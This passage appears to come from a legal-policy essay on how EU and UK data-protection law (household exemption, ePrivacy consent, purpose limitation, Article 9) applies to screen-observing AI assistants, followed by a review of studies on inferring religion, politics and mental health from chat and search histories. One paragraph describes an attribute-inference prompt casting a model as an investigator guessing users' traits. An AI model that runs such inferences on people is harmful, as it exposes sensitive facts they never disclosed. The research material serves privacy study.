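If the designers get everything right, however, the maker isn't a controller and Ruth is exempt, so purpose limitation, Article 9 and the right of access bind nobody. Ruth may not mind, because she can open the user model herself, but Daniel can't and has no one to send a request to.

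The outcome is hardly better if Ruth loses the exemption because she also uses the assistant for work. She then becomes a controller of whatever it has inferred about Daniel's health, and no exception in Article 9 obviously covers her. She would be breaking a law written mainly for organisations by leaving her assistant on. That is a good reason for a court to look first at the maker, which, unlike Ruth, can change the software.

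### Consent to storage on the device

The ePrivacy Directive may apply even where the GDPR doesn't, because it covers information on a user's device whether or not that information is personal data. Article 5(3), the rule behind cookie banners, requires the user's consent before anyone stores information on the device or reads information already there. Consent isn't required for the technical transmission of messages, or for storage or access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user explicitly requested. The UK has a similar rule.

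*Memory as cookies?* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) argues that local AI memory falls under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive because the assistant stores information on the user's phone or computer and reads it back. The paper adds that memory works much like a cookie, since it is used to recognise the user, personalise the service and analyse behaviour over time. Its test requires both storing and reading, which is slightly stricter than the Directive, where either is enough.

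It's less clear who is storing the information. A word processor also writes to Ruth's disk, and it doesn't need to ask for her consent. In guidelines finalised in 2024, Europe's data-protection authorities said that Article 5(3) applies when software sends information to a server, even if the software produced that information on the device. Computer History therefore seems to be covered, but an assistant that sends nothing off the device is a more doubtful case.

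If the rule does apply, the exception for requested services could set a useful limit. Ruth asked for software that remembers her work, which requires recording where she saved a document but not that she is depressed. The maker would need her consent to record her depression, and a general agreement to "memory" might not be specific enough. The rule protects only the user of the device, so it requires Ruth's consent but not Daniel's.

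Zhang and Zhu don't welcome all the consequences of their argument. They cite a 2020 study which found that a cookie banner must meet 22 requirements to comply with both laws. They also fear that the rule could push companies towards the cloud if local memory is less intrusive but costs more to make compliant. That worry is fair for chatbots, whose makers can keep the memory on their own servers. It applies less to screen-observing assistants, because even a cloud version has to read data from Ruth's device before sending it anywhere, so it also needs her consent or an exception.

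The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would move the part of the rule that concerns personal data into a new Article 88a of the GDPR. Consent would still be required by default, with exceptions that include providing a service the person has explicitly requested and measuring audiences in aggregate for the controller's own use. Zhang and Zhu suggest adding a recital to support applying these two exceptions to AI memory. The exception for requested services could cover much of what an assistant stores, but audience measurement has little to do with a file about one person.

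Moving the device rule into the GDPR could matter more than the exceptions. The rule would then presumably be subject to the household exemption and would need a controller to obey it. For an assistant that runs wholly on Ruth's laptop, the Omnibus might therefore remove the one European consent rule that doesn't depend on whether the exemption applies or whether there is a controller. Article 88a isn't law yet, and legislators could prevent this by adding a sentence.

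### The people on the other side of the conversation

A user's control over her assistant doesn't protect the people who write to her. In CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy*, the computer scientist Nabil Benamar points out that a sender's privacy settings are useless once a message reaches a device with an AI agent. The agent can read the message, and the sender has no way of knowing. End-to-end encryption protects messages only until the recipient's device decrypts them.

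The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, replies that this is a problem of human trust more than of technology, because people could always take screenshots of their contacts' messages and store them with a cloud provider. The Foundation accepts that AI amplifies the risk, but the change seems larger than that suggests. Ruth would have to decide to take a screenshot of Daniel's message, and would know she had done it, whereas her assistant captures every message whether or not she thinks about it, and then writes down what the messages imply.

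The designers have a better reply: a local assistant tells Ruth only what Daniel has already told her. This is true of the message about the flat, but not of everything the assistant might work out from two years of messages, such as that Daniel has been drinking again or is seeing somebody else. Local storage keeps such a conclusion from the company but not from Ruth, the person Daniel would most want to keep it from. Even Recall's search can go a little beyond the text on the screen. Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space* says that the search may identify a well-known athlete in a photo from the team jersey and number.

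In May 2025, Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows 11 app by default, to protect correspondents by keeping their messages out of Recall. The app marks its window as copyright-protected video, so any screenshot of it is blank. Signal's jlund complained that Microsoft had left private browsing windows out of Recall but had given messaging apps no setting to exclude themselves. Because the block may stop screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor sight from working properly, Signal made it easy to turn off, after a warning.

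On 20 November 2026 Signal extended this approach to the AI agents that Apple and Google now build into their phones. Signal's president, Whittaker (2026), wrote in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that capture by these agents "imperils the privacy of all the participants in a conversation". The app now prevents screenshots on iOS 27, and on Android it blocks assistants' attempts to read the screen where it can detect them. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, Klosowski (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as a useful new barrier that people get without changing any settings.

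Whittaker acknowledges that an agent might still find Signal's data in the phone's files, and that Signal can't offer the protection on macOS, where Computer History runs, without drastic damage to the app. Whittaker adds that some agents from other companies, such as Meta's Muse, get access through accessibility settings meant for disabled people. Signal wants operating-system companies to give every developer a simple way to keep an app's data from AI systems, and to publish proper documentation of how their agents work.

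Designers of assistants could object that Ruth owns the phone and asked for the help. If she wants her assistant to find the address Daniel sent last week, it isn't obvious why Signal should decide for her. Signal partly answers this objection by letting her switch the block off. Because the block is on by default, her assistant can't read Daniel's message unless she does so, which gives him more protection than the household exemption or Article 5(3). However, the block works only in apps whose makers choose to include it, and Daniel can't check whether Ruth has left it on.

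Companies also reply that confidential computing can keep data safe on a server by sealing the hardware so that even its operator can't look inside. Whittaker doesn't think this is enough, because the same companies still decide how far the guarantee extends. Sealed hardware would reduce the chance that an employee or a thief reads Daniel's message, but the assistant could still draw a conclusion about him and send it back to Ruth.

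### Which facts would decide a case

Whether the fourth view holds for a particular product depends on facts that the word "local" doesn't settle.

| Fact to establish | What follows if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does screen content go to the company's servers, even briefly? | The company is very likely a controller, and needs an Article 9 exception for sensitive content. |
| Do propositions leave later, in prompts, exports or backups? | Each company that receives them for its own purposes has duties of its own, and deletion on the laptop doesn't reach its copies. |
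| Does the maker use the conclusions for its own ends on the device, for example to choose advertisements? | The argument for joint control is strong, although the maker receives nothing. |
| Does the user also rely on the assistant for work, or share what it concludes? | The household exemption becomes doubtful or disappears. |
| Can other programs or people on the device read the user model? | Local storage gives little protection against them, whatever the law says about the maker. |

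A product for which every answer is no would be close to the diary the designers have in mind. Ruth would have little to fear from its maker, and Daniel would still depend on her discretion. No current product discussed here combines that arrangement with an open-ended user model. Recall comes closest on storage, but it doesn't write propositions. Computer History writes something like them, but on OpenAI's servers.

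Outsiders also find these facts hard to establish. Signal's developers spent months forensically investigating Android and iOS to learn what happens when the built-in agents read an app's data, and Whittaker still says the documentation is significantly lacking. Ruth has only a settings page and a privacy policy, so she has to take the company's word for most of it.

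## Whether a general-purpose assistant can have a specific purpose

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a company that receives content from Ruth's screen must say what it wants the content for. Its purposes must be "specified, explicit and legitimate", and it must not later process the content in a way that is incompatible with them. Lawyers disagree about whether a product designed to notice needs its user never mentioned can have such a purpose.

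### What "specified" and "explicit" require

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) is the fullest official explanation of the purpose-limitation rule. The Working Party, through which Europe's data-protection authorities gave joint advice until 2018, was interpreting the GDPR's predecessor, but the GDPR kept the rule's wording almost unchanged.

According to the Working Party, a purpose is specified if it is detailed enough to show which processing it includes and which it doesn't. "Improving users' experience", "marketing purposes" and "future research" will usually fail this test without more detail. The controller must also settle the purpose by the time it collects the data, as the CJEU confirmed in *Digi* (2022), a Hungarian case about a forgotten database.

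How detailed a stated purpose must be depends on the setting. A boutique that posts a paper catalogue to 200 customers can describe its purpose in a sentence. A retailer that sells across Europe and uses complex analytics to target its offers must explain how it processes the data and disclose the criteria it uses to profile people. A controller may group related operations under one overall purpose with sub-purposes, but it shouldn't use a broad heading to justify processing that has little to do with the original aim.

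"Explicit" means the controller must express the purpose so clearly that its staff, contractors, regulators and the people concerned all understand it the same way. Sometimes the purpose is clear from context without a written notice. For example, a firm that installs a heating system needn't explain why it wants the customer's address. "Legitimate" means lawful in a broad sense, which rules out purposes that lead to discrimination.

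According to the Working Party, if a company's stated purpose is vague or misleading, regulators should work out the real one from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect, so a vague purpose does not leave the company free to do what it likes.

### The compatibility test

The second rule forbids only incompatible new uses of data. In *Digi*, the CJEU held that any processing after collection is "further processing", but that its compatibility must be assessed only if the purpose has changed. This gives companies a reason to start with a purpose broad enough to cover every later use, because the compatibility test would then never apply.

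Article 6(4) lists five factors for the controller to consider when the purpose has changed and the new use doesn't rest on the person's consent or on a specific law. One of the Working Party's examples shows how they work. A supermarket searches its loyalty-card records for customers who buy a lot of alcohol or fatty food, and posts them health leaflets as part of a government campaign.

- The link between the two purposes. Teaching people about health has little to do with selling them groceries. The CJEU said in *Digi* that the factors reflect a need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link".
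- The context of collection, including the relationship between the person and the controller. Shoppers would hardly expect a supermarket to analyse their purchases in this way. The Working Party thought that some services, such as email, diaries and "life-logging applications", could lead people to expect stricter confidentiality. Life-logging was probably the closest thing in 2013 to a screen-observing assistant.
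- The nature of the data, especially whether they fall under Article 9. Buying a can of beer reveals nothing sensitive, but the Working Party gave weight to the sensitive inferences that the supermarket could draw from many such purchases.
- The possible consequences for the people concerned. Some customers might find the leaflet helpful, while others might feel singled out. The distress of losing control over one's information also counts.
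- The safeguards. The supermarket told nobody in advance, although it could have asked customers to opt in or simply left the leaflets in the shop.

The Working Party saw serious problems with this use. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* sets out a more lenient reading of Article 6(4), under which satisfying one factor may be enough. That reading is hard to reconcile with *Digi*, where the CJEU told the Hungarian court to apply the factors in light of all the circumstances.

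Two more of the Working Party's examples are closer to what an assistant does. A department store and a garden chain both use loyalty-card purchase data for marketing, the store to predict which customers are pregnant and the chain to predict when a customer will need a new lawnmower. The Working Party found a strong indication of incompatibility in the store's case. It found much less of a problem in the garden chain's, because its customers had opted in and could read how it calculated its offers, and people would not find the prediction objectionable. A general user model could produce both kinds of prediction by the same method and under the same stated purpose, so the compatibility test can treat two inferences by the same product differently.

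The GDPR treats further processing for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the controller applies suitable safeguards. A company might rely on this to study how people use its assistant, but not to maintain a user model. The Working Party said that controllers must ensure such data are not used to support measures or decisions about particular individuals, and supporting them is the purpose of a user model. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved the compatibility test to a new Article 8A of the UK GDPR, with much the same five factors and a list of automatically compatible uses, which includes detecting crime but not advertising.

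### Too broad or too narrow

Suppose the maker of Ruth's assistant states its purpose as "helping the user". That would rule out selling her data, but it's hard to think of an inference about Ruth that it would rule out. The assistant could hold back notifications if it inferred that she was depressed, suggest cheaper products if it inferred that she was short of money, and keep her Sunday mornings free if it inferred that she was a Christian. Data minimisation and storage limitation would then rule out little as well.

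The maker could instead choose "finding documents the user has seen" as its purpose. That is specific and would exclude most of the propositions in a user model, but it would also exclude much of what makes the product attractive. Gumbo suggested renting a suit because it had inferred a need that the user had not stated, and its designers could not have listed every such need beforehand. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise says that it is hard to specify in advance which personal data AI agents in general will process or for what purposes.

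Legislators knew about this kind of problem when they wrote the GDPR, but they kept purpose limitation anyway. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that machine learning is meant to find patterns nobody anticipated, and that many big-data enthusiasts wanted to abolish the principle as outdated. A court is therefore unlikely to excuse an assistant's maker just because the principle suits the technology badly.

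The best defence of the broad purpose is probably a comparison with human assistants. Nobody gives a personal assistant a complete list of the inferences they may draw, yet most people know roughly what the job includes. The Working Party also accepted that a retail bank could describe its main purpose as "providing the financial services requested", which most clients would understand. An assistant's maker could similarly describe its purpose as providing "the help requested".

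However, the word "requested" makes the bank's wording precise, because a customer who asks for a mortgage knows what she has asked for. A screen-observing assistant collects data before the user requests anything, and one like Gumbo also makes unrequested suggestions. Its maker would have to promise whatever help the assistant predicts the user would want, which is much less precise.

### What regulators have said about agents

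In January 2026, the ICO published a report on agentic AI, meaning AI systems that can carry out open-ended tasks using other software. One new risk it lists is that organisations will set their purposes too broadly, to accommodate open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents. Another is that a system will infer or use special category data when nobody intended it to.

According to the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO expects an organisation to have a specified purpose for each stage of processing, including the operation of the finished system. The organisation should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". If an agent could infer special category data while pursuing an innocent purpose, the organisation needs an Article 9 condition and must make people aware of the possibility. Alternatively, it could restrict what the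 system can infer.

The ICO had already taken a similar approach to generative AI. In a consultation that began in 2024, it treated developing a general model and building an application on it as different purposes. It recognised that developers may not know every later use of a model, but expected them to consider the model's functions and the kinds of product it could lead to. This suggests that an assistant's maker could describe it by listing what it does, even if they can't list every need it might meet.

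Dividing the general user model into stages makes the question more concrete. The model's maker can easily explain why the system transcribes the screen, and could probably justify generating a proposition about a project deadline. The maker would find it harder to explain why the revision stage has to produce a statement about Ruth's depression.

The ICO doesn't say how specific a personal assistant's purpose must be. It presents the report as early thoughts and intends to set out its expectations in a code of practice. The organisations it consulted disagreed about how much access an agent should have at first. Some wanted users to choose at the outset what an agent may see, or to widen its access gradually as it proves reliable. Others preferred broad access from the start, because context helps the agent learn and give more personal results.

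*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the ICO's worry about broad purposes rests on a misunderstanding. According to the paper, an agent can't widen its own purpose because its instructions and tools strictly limit it, so if it processes too much, its developer has failed to restrict its access. The paper is right to hold the developer responsible, but it treats what a system can do as its purpose. An assistant that has access to the whole screen and is told to learn about the user stays within its limits when it records her illness, but the ICO would consider those limits too broad.

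The Spanish authority, the AEPD, followed in February with *Agentic artificial intelligence*, which says that using agents may introduce new purposes, additional profiling and data about people whom the processing was never meant to cover. The AEPD adds that these effects depend on how an organisation configures the system and are not inherent in the technology. It also notes that an agent able to view the user's screen gets indirect access to everything the user can see.

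The AEPD's advice on memory is the most relevant to user models. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*, the authority endorses clear rules on what an agent may store, why and for how long. Keeping large amounts of data "just in case", or to improve performance, can conflict with purpose limitation, and so can using one agent for several activities without separating the data. Ruth's assistant mixes data from different activities whenever it uses something from her private messages in a work email.

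### Ways to adapt the principle

Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, think purpose limitation can work for AI if the law applies it to trained models as well as personal data. Under their proposal, whoever trains a model would have to define its purpose, and nobody could use the model for anything else. They worry that someone could take a model trained for a harmless or useful purpose and use it to screen job applicants or set insurance prices. Existing purpose limitation rules may not prevent this if the training data were anonymous.

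Their proposal would help Ruth if the maker trained a new model on its users' propositions and sold it to employers. It would help less with the propositions themselves, which are already personal data. It might also be hard to apply to the assistant's large language model, which its developer trained for almost any use. But the idea that a product derived from data should have its own purpose suits a user model well. Each proposition could carry a label such as "scheduling", and the assistant would retrieve it only for that function.

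*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reaches a similar design from different legal duties. It argues that an agent's accumulated memory can change its behaviour, which matters under the EU's AI Act, and can contain personal data, which matters under the GDPR. Both laws therefore give reasons to limit that memory and to let people audit and erase it.

A maker that followed this advice would publish a list of functions, give each its own subjects and retention period, and add new functions only after telling users. The assistant could still make unrequested suggestions, but only within the listed functions. For example, a "travel and events" function would cover the suit rental, but a guess about Ruth's faith would need a function that required it. However, a maker could include "wellbeing" or "personalisation" in a long list of functions, and regulators would have to reject those for the same reason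 as "helping the user".

### Limits on amount and time

Two CJEU judgments limit what a controller may do even when its purpose is specific.

Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server failure in April 2018 and copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. After fixing the fault, it forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019, an ethical hacker accessed the company's customer data, which covered about 322,000 people, and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. The Hungarian authority fined Digi 100 million forints, then about €248,000, and Digi went to court.

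The CJEU saw no obvious problem with creating the database, because fixing errors is closely linked to providing the service that customers have paid for, and customers could reasonably expect it. But the judges held that storage limitation forbids keeping the copied data for longer than the tests and corrections require, and that Digi's claim of an oversight was irrelevant. Processing that begins lawfully can become unlawful once the data are no longer necessary.

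The same rule applies to a proposition that has served its purpose. "User needs to buy or rent a suit" has no further use after the wedding. The general user model would let it decay without deleting it, which isn't enough under *Digi* unless the maker can show that it still needs the proposition for something. (Whether software can reliably delete what it has inferred is a separate technical question.)

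The second case, *Schrems v Meta* (2024), concerned the privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems and Meta's targeted advertising. The CJEU held that data minimisation forbids a company such as Meta from aggregating and analysing all the personal data it has obtained, on its platform or elsewhere, for such advertising "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of data". According to the National Law Review, the judges called unlimited storage for this purpose a disproportionate interference with users' rights.

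Schrems had also spoken about his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The court held that this did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation, gathered from other companies' websites and apps, to personalise advertising. So if Ruth mentions her therapy in a public talk, that doesn't entitle her assistant's maker to collect evidence of it from her calendar to target advertisements.

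Targeted advertising is a specific enough purpose for most people to understand, but in the Meta case the court ruled that it didn't justify using all types of personal data with no time limit. The ruling covers only advertising, and an assistant's maker would reply that it uses people's data to help them, whereas Meta used the data to sell advertising. That difference is real, but data minimisation applies to every purpose, and an assistant that records all types of data indefinitely resembles the practice the court rejected.

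### Why consent needs a purpose too

It may seem that Ruth could settle the matter by agreeing to everything, since under Article 6(4) a controller that has her consent to a new purpose doesn't have to apply the compatibility test. The assistant's maker will have to ask her anyway, because explicit consent is in practice the only Article 9 exception open to a consumer assistant.

The GDPR defines consent as "specific" and "informed", and Article 9(2)(a) accepts explicit consent to the use of special category data only "for one or more specified purposes". Consent therefore can't make up for a vague purpose, because it requires a specified one. If Ruth ticks a box agreeing that the assistant may use her health data to help her, neither she nor a regulator can tell what she has agreed to. She might welcome appointment reminders but object strongly to a record of her moods.

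This requirement also protects her when the product changes. If she has agreed to health data being used for scheduling, the maker can't later treat that agreement as covering a wellness service. The Working Party gave the example of a photo-sharing site that promised to share pictures only with the people its users chose. Two years later, the site announced that it would treat anyone who didn't remove their photos within 30 days as having agreed to the photos being used for any purpose. The Working Party thought consent obtained this way was unlikely to make up for the change.

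The ICO adds that explicit consent may be hard to obtain for agents unless people have a genuine choice. It suggests a service that works properly without special category data and offers more personalisation to those who want it. If Ruth withdrew her consent, the maker would also have to be able to remove the information, which the ICO expects to be harder with complex agents.

It is also hard to ask for permission at the right time. If the assistant asks Ruth "Is this a therapy appointment, and may I remember it?", it has already made the inference it needs her permission to make. The maker could avoid this by asking about kinds of data in advance, for example whether the assistant may use medical appointments for scheduling. Ruth would then know what the assistant was going to infer and why.

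### One health proposition and three purposes

Ruth's assistant read the calendar entry "Dr Okafor, Thurs 6 pm, 50 min" and wrote "Ruth has started seeing a therapist", with a score of 0.4. The purpose the assistant's maker declared before collecting the entry determines what it may do with that sentence. The table assumes that Ruth has given explicit consent to the use of any health data the declared purpose needs.

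| Declared purpose | What the assistant may infer | What it may keep | What it may reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding something Ruth saw earlier | That Dr Okafor may be a therapist, if a search requires it | The calendar entry, for a stated search period | The entry, for later searches only |
| Scheduling | That Ruth is busy on Thursdays at 6 and may not want to move the appointment | That statement, until the appointments end | The time, but not the reason, when others want to meet her |
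| Advertising | That she may be in therapy, only if she explicitly agreed to this use | Limited data for a limited time | Nothing for other purposes without new consent or a compatibility test |

The assistant hardly ever needs a sensitive inference to find documents. If Ruth types "Okafor", an ordinary text search will find the entry. If she asks for "my therapist's number", the assistant has to work out whom she means, but it can do that when she asks and discard the conclusion once it has answered. Data minimisation would thus allow the assistant to hold the inference for a few seconds but not to store it in a user model.

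Scheduling is a closer case. The maker could argue that an assistant with a record of the therapy will avoid putting a difficult meeting just before it, as a thoughtful secretary might. But the assistant could instead ask whether Ruth wants the hour beforehand kept free, without recording why. The low score further weakens the maker's argument, since by the assistant's own estimate the proposition is more likely to be false than true.

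If the purpose were scheduling, mentioning the therapy in a reply to Ruth's manager would fail the compatibility test. The disclosure has only a weak link to arranging her calendar, and the data concern her health. She entered the appointment for her own use, and disclosing it could affect her career. A safeguard such as encryption would not help, because the manager would still read the email.

Using the proposition for advertising fails more clearly if the maker collected the entry for either of the other purposes. If she explicitly consented to its use specifically for advertising, the maker could show her an advertisement for a meditation app, but *Schrems v Meta* would still limit how much data it used and for how long. According to heise online's *ECJ*, the judgment applies even to users who have consented to advertising. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by banning online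 platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with special category data, though an assistant that publishes nothing may not count as a platform.

If a maker declared all three purposes at once, it would have to justify the proposition separately for each, because the Working Party says that data collected for one purpose may not be necessary for another. Ruth's consent to the use of her health data for scheduling would not allow the advertising department to read the result.

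### What a generous reading excludes

Suppose a court accepted "helping the user with whatever appears on her screen" as a specified purpose. The maker still couldn't use the user model for advertising, sell it to insurers or let an employer use it to assess staff, unless it had declared those purposes separately and met the law's other conditions. It would have to delete propositions once they stopped being useful, and it couldn't keep a guess about Ruth's health merely because the guess might be useful one day. These are substantial limits, but they leave the maker free to infer almost anything that could plausibly help her now.

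Only a ruling on what "specified" means would settle the rest. A national court could ask the CJEU whether a controller may define its purpose as benefiting the user when neither knows, at the time of collection, what help the user will need. A regulator's decision could raise the same question sooner, but it wouldn't bind courts.

If the CJEU accepted general assistance as a specific purpose, purpose limitation would mainly restrict what the company does for its own benefit, and Ruth's protection from unwanted inferences would have to come mostly from Article 9. If the court rejected it, makers would need to list their assistants' functions and use that list to justify each kind of proposition. The court could also hold that the purpose becomes specific only when the user asks for something. An assistant could then perhaps keep a short record of the screen, but it would have to wait for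 Ruth's question before drawing conclusions about her.

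## How accurately sensitive attributes can be inferred from everyday traces

The legal arguments so far rest on the assumption that an assistant could work out from Ruth's screen that she is depressed, or how she votes. Researchers have tested such inferences for more than a decade, but most of their evidence comes from likes, posts and chats, and more of it concerns age or occupation than the attributes Article 9 protects.

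In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used volunteers' Facebook likes to predict attributes that included sexual orientation, ethnicity, religion and political views. Their statistical model first had to be trained on data from many people whose attributes the researchers already knew. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues skipped that step and asked language models to guess facts about Reddit users from their comments. The models guessed well, but the attributes were ones such as age, location, occupation and income, none of which is special category data. Researchers call deriving a hidden attribute from data that do not state it an inference attack, and they still use versions of the 2023 prompt. The version in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference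 Attack in LLMs* (2026) tells the model that it is an expert investigator playing a guessing game, and asks it to reason step by step and give its top three guesses.

### Chat and search histories

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages in which people stated their age, gender, religion or similar facts. Then they asked Llama 3.3, the language model used in the general user model's email study, to guess each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

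They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's "female" guesses that were right, for example) and recall $R$ (the share of women it identified):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Each score is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how many people each answer applied to, and a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 respectively.

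These attributes are the easier ones to infer. For 212 of the Indian volunteers, the study also included Google and YouTube histories and answers to a longer questionnaire that covered religion and the 2024 general election.

| Attribute | Special category? | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Yes | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Vote in 2024 | Yes | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
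| Gender | No | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Education | No | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Income | No | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Age bracket | No | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The high scores for religion are hard to interpret because Zaman and Garimella don't report how many of the 212 belonged to each religion. About 80% of Indians are Hindu. In a sample with that share, answering "Hindu" every time would score 0.71, the same as the model's score from the ChatGPT histories. The 0.83 from YouTube searches is more convincing. The researchers attribute it to people searching for prayers, rituals and translations of scripture. Where there were no such searches, the model used indirect clues, such as whether someone watched Pakistani or Indian dramas.

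Votes were much harder to guess. The model had three options (the ruling party, the main opposition or another party), and its score of 0.29 from viewing histories is probably no better than picking at random. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), however, reports that language models reliably identify political alignment even in conversations that aren't openly political. The two results are compatible, since the model in the Indian study had to name a party and may have known less about the country's politics. But they suggest that "politics" shouldn't be treated as one attribute that a model either can or can't infer.

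Even much simpler software picks up some of these signals. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained basic classifiers on Reddit comments. The classifiers often predicted gender, country of origin and personality type better than a naive guess, though the results depended on the topic.

Llama 3.3's errors in the ChatGPT study followed a pattern. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, but only 56 of the 697 men for women. It identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or Britain 91% of the time. In its written explanations, it treated technical subjects as a sign that a user was male, fluent English as a sign that they were American, and an interest in modern software as a sign that they were young. An assistant with the same biases would be wrong most often about people who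 don't fit these stereotypes, and under *Meta Platforms* a false inference about religion or health gets the same protection as a true one.

Llama 3.3 was released in late 2024, and current models would probably do better. Zaman and Garimella point out that commercial models might refuse some of the questions.

### Conversations about mental health

A more recent model did well on health, though in simulated conversations. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) used 240 profiles from an American health survey. One language model played each person, with instructions to treat personal information as private, and another played a chatbot offering support. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and could make up to three guesses for each of 21 attributes. It attempted about nine attributes per conversation. Its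 first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its guesses was right 94.3% of the time.

GPT-5.4 inferred protected attributes more accurately than some unprotected ones. Its first guess was right 94.9% of the time about mental health conditions and 88.9% about whether the person was currently in counselling, compared with 64.8% for occupation and 58.2% for education. This is partly because the conversations were about mental health, and because there are far more possible occupations than possible answers to a question about counselling.

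GPT-5.4 guessed sexual orientation in only 43 of the 240 conversations, and its first guess was right in 93.0% of those. Since most American adults are heterosexual, guessing "heterosexual" every time might have done about as well.

Wang and colleagues compared their invented conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. Both contained about nine personal attributes per conversation, but GPT-5.4 found evidence of how depressed the person was in 86% of the invented conversations and only 27% of the real ones. The researchers accept that they probably overestimate exposure for mental health and underestimate it for demographic facts. The test is also somewhat circular, because one language model guesses what another meant by "depressed", and both learned how depressed people talk from similar text.

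### What people state outright

Users sometimes disclose sensitive information directly, so an assistant doesn't always have to infer it. In the unfiltered ChatGPT histories, Zaman and Garimella's software found personal information in about a third of 1.24 million messages. Of those messages, 3.9% concerned physical health, 3.0% religion, 1.5% political views, 1.4% mental health and 0.1% sexual orientation. These percentages are small, but a person can send thousands of messages in a year. The percentages may be too high, because the model was instructed to assume that people were asking about themselves, so it would have counted Ruth's search for her brother's medicine as a disclosure about her own health.

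ChatGPT also stores some of this. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 memories from the accounts of 80 people, who had requested their data under the GDPR and donated them. In 96% of cases the researchers found no request from the user to remember anything. About 7% of the memories contained special category data, most often about health, and 54% of participants had at least one such memory. OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unless the user asked. (GPT-4o did the sorting and agreed with human annotators on 74% of a sample, so these shares are approximate.)

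Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the memories were grounded in what the user had said. That is reassuring about accuracy, but it also means ChatGPT's memory mostly records what users disclose. It is therefore weak evidence about a system such as the general user model, which is designed to infer more than people say.

### The General User Model's accuracy

In the first of two evaluations of Shaikh and colleagues' system, 18 people gave it the last 200 emails from their main inboxes. Each then judged 30 propositions, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simplified versions. They judged 76.15% of the full system's propositions correct, including all those with the top confidence score.

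Accuracy doesn't show whether the other confidence scores mean anything, so the researchers also calculated a Brier score, the average squared distance between the confidence and the truth:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

$p_i$ is the confidence in a proposition, and $y_i$ is 1 if the participant judged it correct and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the assistant gives "Ruth has started seeing a therapist" a confidence of 0.4. The proposition adds $(0.4-1)^2 = 0.36$ to the sum if she has and 0.16 if she hasn't. A system that was always certain and always right would score 0, and one that always gave a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

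The full system scored 0.17. A version that couldn't retrieve older propositions scored 0.36, although it was nearly as accurate (73.28%). Retrieval therefore improved the confidence scores much more than the accuracy of the propositions. But 0.17 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 that the system would get by giving every proposition a confidence of 0.76, the share that were correct.

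In the second study, which used five people's screens over five days, participants judged 79% of the propositions correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than if every proposition had been scored 0.5. Shaikh and colleagues still describe the system as calibrated in both studies. They attribute the error to underconfidence, meaning that propositions were true more often than their scores implied. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence in an assistant that might interrupt its user, but it is less reassuring for privacy, because a guess about someone's health with a score of 0.4 could be right much more than 40% of the time. Neither study breaks its results down by subject, so it is unknown whether this happens with health.

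Most of the published propositions are about work, email habits or money, and few concern protected attributes. In the email study, Shaikh and colleagues told participants to skip any proposition that violated their privacy, and participants flagged seven of 180. The 76.15% accuracy figure therefore seems to leave out some of the propositions that matter most here. Gumbo did make sensitive inferences in the screen study, and one participant was uncomfortable that it had made and saved them. It had treated those subjects as acceptable to store because the participant had discussed them with other people.

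Participants judged propositions about themselves, which is useful because nobody is better placed to say whether, for example, they are unhappy at work. But some of the propositions would be true of almost anyone, such as that a participant knew investing carries risks. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate, and one participant praised the system by saying that people should use it instead of zodiac signs. Including some propositions about other people would have been a useful check for this.

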